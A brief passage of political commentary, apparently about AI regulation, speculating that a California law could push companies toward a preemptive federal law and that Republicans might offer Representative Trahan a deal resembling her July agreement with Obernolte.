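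If California passes it, the companies will have a much stronger reason to want a federal law, but they will want one that stops states from setting stricter rules. Republicans could then offer Trahan strong federal powers in exchange for overriding California's law, which is close to the deal she made with Obernolte in July. She would have to decide whether to accept, with a Democratic House majority that mostly disliked the idea the first time.
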